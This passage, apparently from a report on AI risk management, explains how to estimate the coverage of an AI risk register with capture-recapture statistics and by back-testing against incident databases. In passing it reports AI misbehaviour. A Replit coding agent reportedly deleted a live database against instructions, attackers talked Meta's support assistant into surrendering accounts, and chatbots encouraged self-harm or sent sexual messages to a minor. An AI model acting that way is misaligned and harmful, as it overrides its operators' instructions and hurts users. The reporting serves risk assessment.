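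Suppose each person accepts 25 pairs as matches, and 18 of those pairs are the same. They disagree on 14 of the 3,000 pairs, which is 99.5 percent agreement, but this overstates how well they agree on matches because nearly all pairs are obvious mismatches. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.72. The company should report kappa and also state that both people accepted 18 of the 32 pairs that at least one of them accepted. They then discuss the 14 disputed pairs and accept two more, which makes 20 matches and leaves 90 distinct scenarios.

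Chains of matches can join descriptions of different scenarios. "A repeated reminder leads to a second insulin dose" may match "the chatbot gives a wrong dose", which may match "the chatbot gives bad medical advice". Merging all three would hide the insulin scenario. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (Berenberg and Bagrow, 2018) merged every description in such a chain, but set a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had a language model reread each group of more than two linked descriptions and split it if it contained more than one issue. For a risk register, a person should reread and split the groups.

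Liu and colleagues also show how much the measured overlap between two lists depends on the rule for counting a match. They compared criticisms of the same AI research papers by two committees that had not communicated. When a match had to be an exact restatement, 12 percent of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other's reviews. When a match could be the same point at a different level of detail, the figure was 34 percent.

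### Two lists and one formula

Let N be the unknown total number of scenarios, n₁ and n₂ the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of scenarios on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all scenarios, the share of it that also appears on the first list should be about the same as the first list's share of the total:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

For the chatbot, this gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. The formula tends to overshoot when lists are short, and it gives no answer if they have nothing in common. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

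N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 21 − 1 ≈ 147

The two teams found 90 of an estimated 147 scenarios, or about 61 percent, so about 57 are still missing. The two hospital teams each listed about 50 ways antibiotic treatment could fail, with 17 in common. By the same formula, they found about 58 percent of the total.

The estimate is imprecise even if all its assumptions hold. Berenberg and Bagrow use a related formula that also gives a standard error. For the chatbot's numbers, the estimated total is 154 scenarios, with a standard error of 23. The range within two standard errors is about 108 to 199 scenarios, or coverage between 45 and 83 percent.

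Disagreements about matching can matter just as much. The next table applies Chapman's formula to the same two lists.

| Pairs counted as matches | Matches | Distinct scenarios | Estimated total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those both people accepted | 18 | 92 | 163 | 57% |
| Those accepted after discussion | 20 | 90 | 147 | 61% |
| All those that either person accepted | 32 | 78 | 93 | 84% |

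A looser rule for what counts as the same scenario makes the lists overlap more, so the estimated total falls faster than the number of distinct scenarios and coverage appears to rise. A company could improve its score by 23 points just by loosening the rule. It should therefore choose the rule before anyone calculates the result, and publish the strict and loose figures together.

Berenberg and Bagrow studied statements such as "virus causes sickness", which are similar to harm scenarios. By comparing three collections of these statements, they estimated that people recognize about 293,000 causes and effects. The collections held about 6 percent of these but only about 0.2 percent of the estimated links between them, although the second figure is very uncertain. A register might therefore mention most hazards and harms but include few of the chains that connect them.

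### Eight workshops

With more than two lists, the company can use Chao2, an estimator the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting species. Its inputs are the number of lists (t), the number of distinct scenarios (S), the number that appear on exactly one list (f₁) and the number that appear on exactly two (f₂).

Scenarios that came up once or twice reveal the most about those that never came up. Suppose each of the rarer scenarios comes up λ times on average in the whole series of workshops. By the laws of chance, the numbers that come up zero times, once and twice should be roughly in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number that never came up is then about f₁² / 2f₂. The bias-corrected version adjusts this for small numbers and still works when f₂ is zero:

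N ≈ S + ((t − 1) / t) × f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

Suppose the company holds eight workshops, which produce 100 distinct scenarios. Sixty come from only one workshop, 20 from two, and the other 20 from three or more. The simple version gives 60² / (2 × 20) = 90 missing scenarios. The corrected version gives 7/8 × (60 × 59) / (2 × 21), or about 74. With the corrected estimate, the total is about 174, so the list covers about 57 percent of the scenarios.

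*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies related methods to machine-learning systems, describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound. If some scenarios are much harder to think of than others, the true total is probably higher than 174.

### When to stop looking

A company deciding whether to hold a ninth workshop may care less about the total than about what the workshop would add. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this from the scenarios that came up only once. Suppose the eight workshops mentioned scenarios 180 times, counting each scenario once per workshop. If a randomly chosen mention had come last, it would have been new only if no other workshop had mentioned the same scenario, which is true of 60 of the 180. The chance that the next mention will be new is therefore about 60 / 180, or 33 percent.

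This differs from the share of scenarios still missing, which is 43 percent by the Chao2 estimate. The missing scenarios are mostly ones people rarely think of, so they make up a smaller share of future mentions than of all scenarios. Neither figure measures the share of harm that is missing, because a scenario people rarely mention may be the most harmful.

By the same reasoning, a ninth workshop would probably add about seven scenarios, since each of the first eight contributed an average of 60 / 8 = 7.5 that no other workshop found. If a workshop costs $4,000, each new scenario would cost about $570, which is cheap if even one of them is serious. The company could decide in advance to stop when it expects the next workshop to add fewer than two scenarios. It should then change the method or the kind of participants, because reaching that point shows only that more workshops of the same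 kind would find few new scenarios.

The rule needs more data than most companies will have. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate. With 180 independent mentions, the estimate has at least a 95 percent chance of being within 38 percentage points of the truth. Guaranteeing five points at the same confidence would take more than 10,000 mentions. The typical error is much smaller, but the guarantee assumes that mentions are independent, and in a workshop one person's remark prompts another's.

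Estimates from small samples are especially unstable. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answered one question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning was 3 / 15, or 20 percent, close to the actual 21 percent. If one of those three answers had repeated the most common meaning, the estimate would have been 13 percent, and if one of the repeated answers had been new, it would have been 27 percent. The paper proposes a correction that moves the estimate toward 50 percent when most of the evidence comes from single mentions. Instead of applying the correction, a small company can avoid basing its decision on a difference of a few scenarios.

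### When the assumptions fail

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out four assumptions behind the two-list formula: the lists are independent, every item has the same chance of being on a list, the population does not change, and nobody misidentifies an item. A risk register will break all four to some degree, but the direction of each error is fairly predictable.

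| Assumption | How a register can break it | Estimated total | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | Both teams have just read the same news story | Too low | Too high |
| Independent lists | One team concentrates on health and the other on money | Too high | Too low |
| Equal chance of being found | Every team thinks of vivid harms, and few think of slow ones | Too low | Too high |
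| Fixed population | Between the sessions, an update removes some scenarios and creates others | Too high | Too low |
| Correct matching | People overlook matches | Too high | Too low |
| Correct matching | People match scenarios that differ | Too low | Too high |

When some scenarios are easier to find than others, the estimated total can be far too low even if neither team makes a mistake. Suppose the chatbot really has 200 scenarios. Each team has a 60 percent chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 150 hard ones. On average, each team lists 30 easy scenarios and 15 hard ones, and the two lists share 19.5, of which 18 are easy. The simple formula gives 45 × 45 / 19.5, or about 104 scenarios. The teams have found about 70 between them, so they would estimate their coverage at 68 percent when it is really 35 percent.

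Impossible scenarios instead make the estimate too high, because they lengthen one list and don't appear in the others. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026. They ran a simple text search for places where one part of the proof uses another, then compared the results with a complete index. Of the uses the search reported, 82 percent were real, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true total. They note that this follows from the formula, since 1 / 0.82 = 1.22. If a model's list contains many harms that could not happen with this chatbot, the company will overestimate how many scenarios it has missed.

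These errors can partly cancel out, but the team shouldn't rely on that. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that a register team could borrow. The way the data are grouped should not much affect the estimate, so the company could calculate Chao2 twice, first treating each participant's sheet as a list and then each workshop. If the two totals are far apart, the company shouldn't put much trust in either.

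### Two runs of one model

Running a language model twice is a tempting way to get two lists because it costs almost nothing. Suppose the company gives the same model the same prompt twice, and each run produces 50 scenarios, 45 of which appear in both. Chapman's formula estimates a total of about 55.5 scenarios. The runs produced 55 distinct ones, so coverage appears to be 99 percent.

The two runs badly violate the first two assumptions because they have the same training and prompt, and therefore the same gaps. The 99 percent measures only how consistently the model repeats itself. A model that could produce only ten harms would score 100 percent if it listed all ten in both runs.

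Models also repeat themselves when generating other kinds of ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) found that the more research ideas a model generated, the more often it produced duplicates. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 48 percent of the concepts in a pool of 990 ideas from GPT-4o were unique, compared with 99 percent for people. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same pattern when given a plain prompt. Asking GPT-4o to adopt different personas and reason step by step closed the gap on this measure, but not on a second one.

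Meincke and colleagues used a method modeled on capture-recapture to estimate how many unique product ideas GPT-4 could ever produce. The estimate was about 3,700 with their basic prompt and about 4,700 with a prompt that split the task into steps. Someone who had collected all 3,700 using only the basic prompt would have believed the search was complete, although the same model could produce about a thousand more. Meincke and colleagues say they can estimate only how many ideas a particular technique can find, not how many exist.

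A model's list is more informative when paired with a list by people who haven't seen it. The two lists still aren't independent, because the model learned from texts that people wrote, but they should share fewer blind spots than lists from two runs of the model.

### How the estimates have fared elsewhere

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people inspect it, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The most useful test for a register team is *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). It used eight documents whose defects were already known, and compared the estimates from inspections by NASA professionals with the true numbers.

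Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the better methods, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5 to 16 percent. Chao's estimators came closest on average but occasionally gave enormous overestimates. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife method for four inspectors, and suggest treating a Chao estimate with care if it is more than about 50 percent above the others. The simplest jackknife adds f₁ × (t − 1) / t to the number already found. For the eight workshops, this gives 100 + 60 × 7/8, or about 153 scenarios, reasonably close to Chao2's 174.

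*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. They proposed using experience from earlier inspections to correct the estimate. A company with no earlier registers can't do that, so it should assume its estimated total is too low.

Fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail, provides much larger samples. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each new behavior of the software as a species and tested the estimators on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. It found that the estimators were reasonably accurate and improved as the sample grew. This is encouraging, but a fuzzer can run millions of tests, whereas eight workshops produced 180 mentions. Liyanage and colleagues also object that nobody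 knows the true totals for large, complex programs, so the accuracy of the estimates remains uncertain. They planned to test 12 estimators on artificial programs with known totals.

Peer review is a closer comparison, because qualified people read the same thing and describe its problems in their own words. Liu and colleagues analyzed reviews of 298 papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Each paper had six to eleven reviewers, who together raised an average of 27 distinct issues. Of these issues, 81 percent appeared in only one review. The Chao2 estimate of the total for a typical paper was about 90 issues. On average, one reviewer found about 6 percent of the estimated total, a committee of three or four found 18 percent, and all the reviewers found 31 percent.

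If risk workshops are similar, one team's list is a small sample of what other qualified people would name. The figures depend on a language model's judgment of which issues matched. The totals may also be too high, because the papers contradicted 18 percent of the concrete criticisms.

The same study gives a reason not to delete scenarios that only one person named. Criticisms that both committees raised were no more likely to be right than those that only one committee raised. Yet the senior reviewers who wrote the final decisions repeated 57 percent of the issues that three or more reviewers raised and only 6 percent of those that one reviewer raised.

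Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether the overlap between incomplete logs can be used to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions all of them missed. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, repeatedly interrupted the programs that delivered the logs, and kept a hidden count of the true number of actions. The main method compared logs of the agent's requests with the state in which the agent left the system. Its 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97 percent). Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting all of these as failures lowers the success rate to 90 percent.

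When Theodoro used only two logs of the same kind, the interval contained the true value in just 10 of the 277 runs. A single interruption had removed the same actions from both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had missed. This is the best available evidence against estimating a register's coverage from two runs of one model, or from two teams of similar engineers.

In Theodoro's earlier experiments, the method also failed without any sign in the results. Matching actions by what they did, instead of by identification number, lowered the success rate in one setting from 95 to 40 percent. Scenarios have no identification numbers, so a register team must match them by content. The successful runs also involved an easier problem, because on average only 7 percent of the actions were missing from every log, whereas about 40 percent of the chatbot's scenarios are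 missing from both lists.

### Nobody seems to have tried it on an AI risk register

As of December 2026, no published AI risk register appears to include this kind of estimate. Related work includes Potts and colleagues' estimate for the warfarin service. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that estimates the completeness of security audits done by language models, treating each angle of the audit as a separate list. *I2D2* (2022) applied Chapman's formula to general statements a model had written, such as facts about fruit, but drew both samples from the same collection. Slattery and colleagues used software to decide when to stop screening papers for the MIT AI Risk Repository, but their stopping rule concerned papers likely to be relevant, not risks still missing.

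One obstacle is that teams seldom keep their original sheets. The repository does record which document named each risk, so someone could treat its 74 documents as 74 lists. But an estimate based on its 24 subdomains would mean little, because the researchers shaped the subdomains to fit the documents. Even the welfare of AI systems, one of the least common subjects, appears in about two documents. If no subdomain appears in only one document, f₁ is zero and Chao2 estimates that no subdomains are missing. An estimate based on the 1,725 individual risks would be more informative, but someone would first have to match them across documents.

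### What no list would ever contain

A scenario that nobody involved could think of has no effect on n₁, n₂ or m. If the chatbot had 300 such scenarios, the two teams would write the same lists, and Chapman's formula would still give 147. All these methods estimate how many scenarios the same kinds of people would eventually find by working in the same way. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their estimate excludes any point that nobody in their pool of reviewers would raise. The chatbot's 61 percent is therefore coverage of the scenarios these teams could have found, and coverage of everything that could go wrong is probably lower.

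Lists from very different sources reduce the problem, because more scenarios then have some chance of being on at least one list. The company could compare its staff's list first with one by engineers elsewhere, then with one by users and their relatives. Suppose the first comparison gives an estimated total of 100 scenarios and the second gives 250. The first estimate may be too low because engineers think alike. The second may be too high, since people with different experience may each name things that the other group never would. The company should publish both figures and describe who wrote each list.

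A company can also plant known problems and count how many its team finds. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. The chatbot company could hide ten flaws in a test copy of the app, such as a reminder that repeats after a change of time zone. If the team finds six of them, it has perhaps found 60 percent of the real flaws too. But critics of Mills's method argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Someone also has to think of a flaw before planting it, so this test has the same limit as the lists. Real incidents don't have that limit, so they can reveal scenarios that every team would have missed.

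## Testing a register against later incidents

A back-test compares a register frozen at a past date with later incidents. It can reveal a gap only after someone has suffered harm and someone has reported it.

### The procedure

The company first saves a dated copy of its register that nobody can edit. Later changes don't count, even if they only clarify an old entry, because people who know what happened tend to reword entries to fit. If a language model wrote any of the entries, its training data must end before the incidents begin, or the data may include reports of them.

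The company then decides which incidents to use before looking at any. The chatbot company might take every harm from a companion app that certain databases record over the next 12 months, along with the complaints it receives itself. It has to decide whether near misses count, since definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include harm that has not yet happened, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). It should also date each incident by when the harm began. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that databases dated incidents a median of 117 days after that point. If the company used the database's date, a register entry added after the harm began but before that date would look like a forecast.

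Next, the company writes down two matching rules. Under the category rule, an incident matches an entry if both fall in the same subdomain, out of MIT's 24. Under the scenario rule, both must involve the same hazard, group of people and failed control.

The people who apply the rules should not know which answer would please the company. The company can mix the register's entries with entries from a public checklist, remove anything that shows where each came from, and give the mixture to two people outside the product team. The checklist also provides a baseline. If it matches as many incidents as the register does, the company's own workshops did little to improve the register's coverage of later incidents.

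The score is the number of incidents that match at least one entry, divided by the number of incidents in the test. Repeated incidents can distort it. If 40 of 50 incidents are account thefts, a single entry on account theft produces a score of 80 percent. The company should group incidents that fit the same scenario and also report a second score that counts each group once.

### Ninety percent by category, thirty percent by scenario

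Suppose the chatbot company froze an early version of its register on January 1 and collected ten distinct incidents from companion apps over the following year. The incidents are invented for this example.

| Later incident | Closest entry in the frozen register | Same category? | Same scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app recommends a dangerous dose of painkillers, and the user takes it | The chatbot gives a wrong dose, and the user takes it | Yes | Yes |
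| A thief gets into an account and publishes the conversations | The same | Yes | Yes |
| An update changes a persona, and a dependent user breaks down | The same | Yes | Yes |
| A company sells users' conversations to an advertiser | A thief publishes conversations | Yes | No |
| A crisis filter ignores a suicidal message in Portuguese | The filter misses a veiled mention of suicide in English | Yes | No |
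| A persona sends sexual messages to a 14-year-old | The persona insults an adult | Yes | No |
| A scammer copies a persona's voice and asks a user for money | A scammer buys gifts with a stolen card | Yes | No |
| A reminder repeats in a new time zone, and a user injects insulin twice | A reminder fails to arrive | Yes | No |
| A persona encourages a user to confront a neighbor, who gets hurt | The persona agrees with a deluded user, who ends up in hospital | Yes | No |
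| Actors discover that a company has copied their voices without paying | None | No | No |

The register scores 90 percent by category and 30 percent by scenario. The controls for the listed scenarios would have done little about most of these incidents. For example, a spending check that catches stolen cards does not stop a scammer who uses a copied voice. A manager who saw only the category score might wrongly conclude that the search for scenarios was almost finished.

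Ten incidents are also too few for a precise score. If they were a random sample, the true share by scenario could be from about 11 to 60 percent, so a score of 40 percent next year would be weak evidence that the register had improved.

The missed incidents are more useful than the score. For each one, someone should search the old workshop sheets and the list of rejected notes. Perhaps a reviewer proposed the Portuguese message and an engineer dismissed it as too rare. If so, the company needs to change how it deletes entries. The actors were probably outside a scope that listed only users and their relatives. If nobody mentioned the time zone, more brainstorming might not have helped, but a tester with a phone could have found the fault in an afternoon.

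### How incidents get into the databases

Researchers take most of their incidents from three public collections. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also covers broader disputes, such as those over misleading marketing or environmental damage, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records incidents and also hazards that could plausibly lead to them.

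| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Reports that contributors submit, mostly news articles | Media coverage | Groups of news articles from a commercial platform |
| Who decides what enters | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | More than 2,200 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The AIAAIC figure comes from *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), and the others come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The monitor is the largest partly because it processes articles in a moving four-day window, so a story that a newspaper picks up a week later may count as a second incident.

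Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize that an AI system caused it, and a record of it has to survive. The record must reach someone who reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If the woman who injected insulin twice blamed herself, her case would stop at the second filter. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

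The filters are much more likely to let through a shocking reply to an American user that spreads on social media than a credit-scoring system that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media to the AI Incident Database, and almost exclusively from reports in English. In AIAAIC data analyzed by *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), 47 percent of incidents were in the United States, 6.5 percent in the United Kingdom and 5.9 percent in China. The chatbot company could therefore score well on incidents among its English-speaking users and know almost nothing about incidents among its other users.

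Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much stronger. A fall in recorded harms from companion apps might then mean only that journalists were covering those harms less.

Some harms have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. According to the paper, it is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, or when the harm to the families could be said to have ended. Without a start date, someone running a back-test can't tell whether such a case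 came before or after the register was frozen.

A database entry can also represent one person or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or suicide in the United States, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests with no victim, and three were composite accounts of wider patterns. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A back-test that counts entries would give a composite account the same weight as one person's death.

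### Developers, researchers and 869 incidents

Despite these biases, incidents can show what experts tend to neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao and colleagues, found this for fraud. It compared 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, with 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. The model cards were taken from Hugging Face in July 2024. GPT-4o sorted the incidents and the developers' risks into MIT's seven domains. The table shows five of them.

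| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Researchers wrote much more about socioeconomic harm than its share of incidents would suggest. Rao and colleagues do not think this was a mistake. Harm to society takes longer to develop and is harder to trace, so it is less likely to appear in news reports.

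These percentages measure how much of a list concerns each kind of harm, not whether the list describes the incidents that later occur. Suppose two of the chatbot register's 50 entries concern malicious use, matching the developers' 4 percent. Those two entries could describe every scam that later occurs, while another register could devote 11 of its 50 entries to malicious use, matching the 22 percent share among incidents, and describe none of them. The developers' figures also include copied text, since the 37,401 mentions contain only 2,863 distinct risks.

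Each category's share of incidents depends as much on the database as on what actually happened. Malicious use made up 22 percent of incidents in this study, but 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled in 2026 from all three collections. When they kept only incidents they could compare with the filings of companies registered with the American securities regulator, the share fell to 8 percent, largely because nobody could name the organization behind many scams and deepfakes. Fraud and disinformation accounted for almost all the malicious use in the AI Incident Database, whereas in *RiskNet* (2026), which also collects incidents from the news, the second-largest subdomain is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at 18 percent. A developer's register could therefore appear to cover later incidents well or poorly depending on which collection the tester chose.

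The comparison is not a back-test either, because most of the incidents happened before the lists were written. Someone who wrote a model card in 2024 could have read about the scams of 2023, so including scams in the card does not show foresight.

Rao and colleagues have the data for a real test. They also analyzed model cards from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found 474 distinct mentions of risk. Malicious use has since grown fourfold, to 4 percent of mentions, so it must have been about 1 percent then, or roughly five mentions. A tester could use those 474 mentions as a fixed list and count how many of the incidents that began after October 2022 match one of them.

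### Company filings as frozen registers

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks, and can face legal liability if they mislead them. They do this in dated filings that they can't later change unnoticed. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings for the closest thing yet to a back-test of AI risk lists. They gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed both before and after.

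Two language models labeled the incidents and the passages about AI with MIT's subdomains. The main model agreed closely with a person on 100 incidents (kappa 0.92). The models labeled incidents and filings separately, and the researchers compared the labels only afterwards, which made it harder to stretch a passage to fit an incident.

Allmendinger and colleagues report that companies never disclosed the type of risk behind half of the incidents. For another 5 percent, companies disclosed the type only afterwards, so a back-test has to count those incidents as misses too. The next table, based on their data, shows how many incidents had a match in a filing already in force. The last row is an estimate from a sample of 94 incidents.

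| What counts as a match | Incidents with an earlier match |
|---|---|
| Any AI harm | 71% |
| The same one of 7 domains | 53% |
| The same one of 24 subdomains | 45% |
| A passage about that harm from the same kind of system or use | About 22–24% |

The score falls by two-thirds from the loosest rule to the strictest, as in the invented example. Many matches rely on very general sentences. For example, Microsoft's earlier warning to investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as a match for its Bing chatbot making things up in long conversations. The warning is true but too general to help an engineer choose a control. More than half of the specific matches in the sample came from Tesla, whose filings described crashes of cars using its driver-assistance software. That suggests a company can be specific about one product with a long record of accidents.

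Scores by subdomain have risen quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Most companies started to mention AI harms after ChatGPT appeared, and a longer list matches more incidents. They do not seem to have added risks in response to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6 percent followed a similar incident of its own in the previous year.

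The filings are a poor substitute for a risk register in one respect. Companies are legally required to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a company may know of a harm to the public and have no duty to mention it. Filings in force covered 62 percent of system failures but only 1 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or the concentration of power. A private register might cover more of these harms. Still, Alphabet, Meta and Snap left the risks of relying on their chatbots largely undisclosed, and those risks are relevant to any company that sells a companion chatbot.

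### Fitting incidents to a taxonomy

A team can also check which incidents in a set don't fit a taxonomy. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, using 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They merged earlier taxonomies of harm, had two people label the incidents, and revised the categories where incidents didn't fit. The final taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories.

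Only one of the 41, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier work they reviewed. It occurs when AI-generated material floods a space meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online.

The test found one new harm in 499 incidents, which suggests that existing categories cover most of what gets reported. But one of the earlier taxonomies had been developed partly with reported incidents, which made the test easier. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up over years. Nearly any incident will fit one of 41 broad headings, so the result is weak evidence of how well the categories cover scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues, by contrast, had to extend an existing taxonomy to fit their workplace scenarios, and ended with 15 categories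 and 44 subcategories.

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, and most of the 499 harmed people who had not used the AI system. A chatbot register that covers only harm to users would leave those people out.

*The Agent Incident Registry* is a more specialized collection, covering failures and weaknesses of AI agents and other autonomous systems. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. They then classified the records using a list of ten agent risks from the software security organization OWASP, and marked 36 as outside the list's scope instead of forcing them into the nearest category. Most of the 36 were failures of perception or planning in systems that do not generate text or images. A register team should also mark incidents that don't fit, because forcing a match hides a gap in the register.

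The other 451 records all received at least one of the ten codes, and 350 received more than one. This is again a result by category and not a back-test, because OWASP published its list in December 2025 and the records go back to 2022. Testing the list on records of events after its publication would be straightforward.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. It contains 92 failures in which no attacker took part, and 87 of these harmed someone. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involves an attacker, so a company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for a failure like Replit's.

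Only 184 of the 487 records describe harm to a real person or organization. Most of the rest are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported, so a back-test on all 487 would partly measure how well a register predicts what researchers choose to study. The registry's makers also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

### A forecast from 2018

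Old forecasts are good for back-testing because their writers could not have known what came next. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covers technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone uses or subverts AI to undermine another's security.

| What they expected | What later incidents include |
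|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people with synthetic speech | Fraudsters used deepfakes of executives to cheat several companies |
| Propagandists target people and manipulate videos | A fake video showed an American congressman promising military support for a Taiwanese party |
| Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems | In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts |
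| Attackers direct a swarm of thousands of micro-drones | No obvious match in the studies above |

The first two are good matches even under a fairly strict rule. The third is looser, because Brundage and colleagues' examples were poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model, not a conversation with a helpful assistant. The swarm's absence from these studies shows little, since most of them concentrate on chatbots, generated media and software agents.

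Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded algorithmic bias, mass unemployment and races between companies that neglect safety from their forecast. Their scope also leaves out unintended harm, such as a lawyer presenting AI-invented cases in court. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be outside it too, since nobody had sent the agents to attack the company. A tester should report such cases separately, because a stated exclusion is a different failing from an oversight.

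The report's summary of threats does not mention sexual images made without the subject's consent. This omission is harder to excuse, because such images are within scope, as one person uses AI to harm another, and Li and colleagues found that they made up most of the cases in which malicious use caused psychological harm. The summary does mention "privacy invasion", but that would cover these images only under a loose rule.

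A proper test would extract every scenario from the 2018 report, mix in invented ones, and have people search the databases for each without knowing which came from the report. It would also need a rule for incidents that happened after the report's five-year period. That period ended in February 2023, three years before the attack on Meta's assistant, but it applied to the technology, not to when the crime would happen.

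Two other lists could be tested in the same way. Caldwell and colleagues ranked AI-enabled crimes in 2020, so a tester could check whether the highest-ranked crimes became more of a problem than the lowest-ranked ones. This is a harder test than checking whether each crime occurred at all. The DeepMind taxonomy of language-model risks separates risks that people had already observed from anticipated ones, and only the anticipated ones can be used to test foresight.

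### Harms that leave no incident

A control that works prevents the incidents that would match its entry. If the chatbot company caps spending on virtual gifts, nobody runs into debt, and the entry has no match at the end of the year. A manager might then delete the entry and later remove the cap. The company can avoid this by counting each purchase the cap blocks as a near miss.

Other entries describe harms that have not had time to appear. The widower who gradually stops seeing his friends may take three years to become seriously ill, so a 12-month test would count the scenario as unmatched. Each entry could include a rough estimate of how long the harm would take to appear, and the company could leave the entry out of the score until that time has passed.

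The test leaves out harms that nobody reports, whether or not the register lists them. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched. The EU's AI Act requires some developers and users of AI to report serious incidents, but the reports go to authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The chatbot company can look for unreported harm by interviewing former users and checking a sample of old conversations, and it should include what it finds in the back-test.

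Rare catastrophes are the hardest scenarios to test. Suppose a scenario that would kill many users has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. There is a 98 percent chance that it won't happen during a two-year test, and if it doesn't, a register that omits it will score the same as one that includes it. The company would have to wait about 300 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. A hundred similar companies could pool three years of records, but if they all rent the same model, those records would provide much less evidence than 300 independent years.
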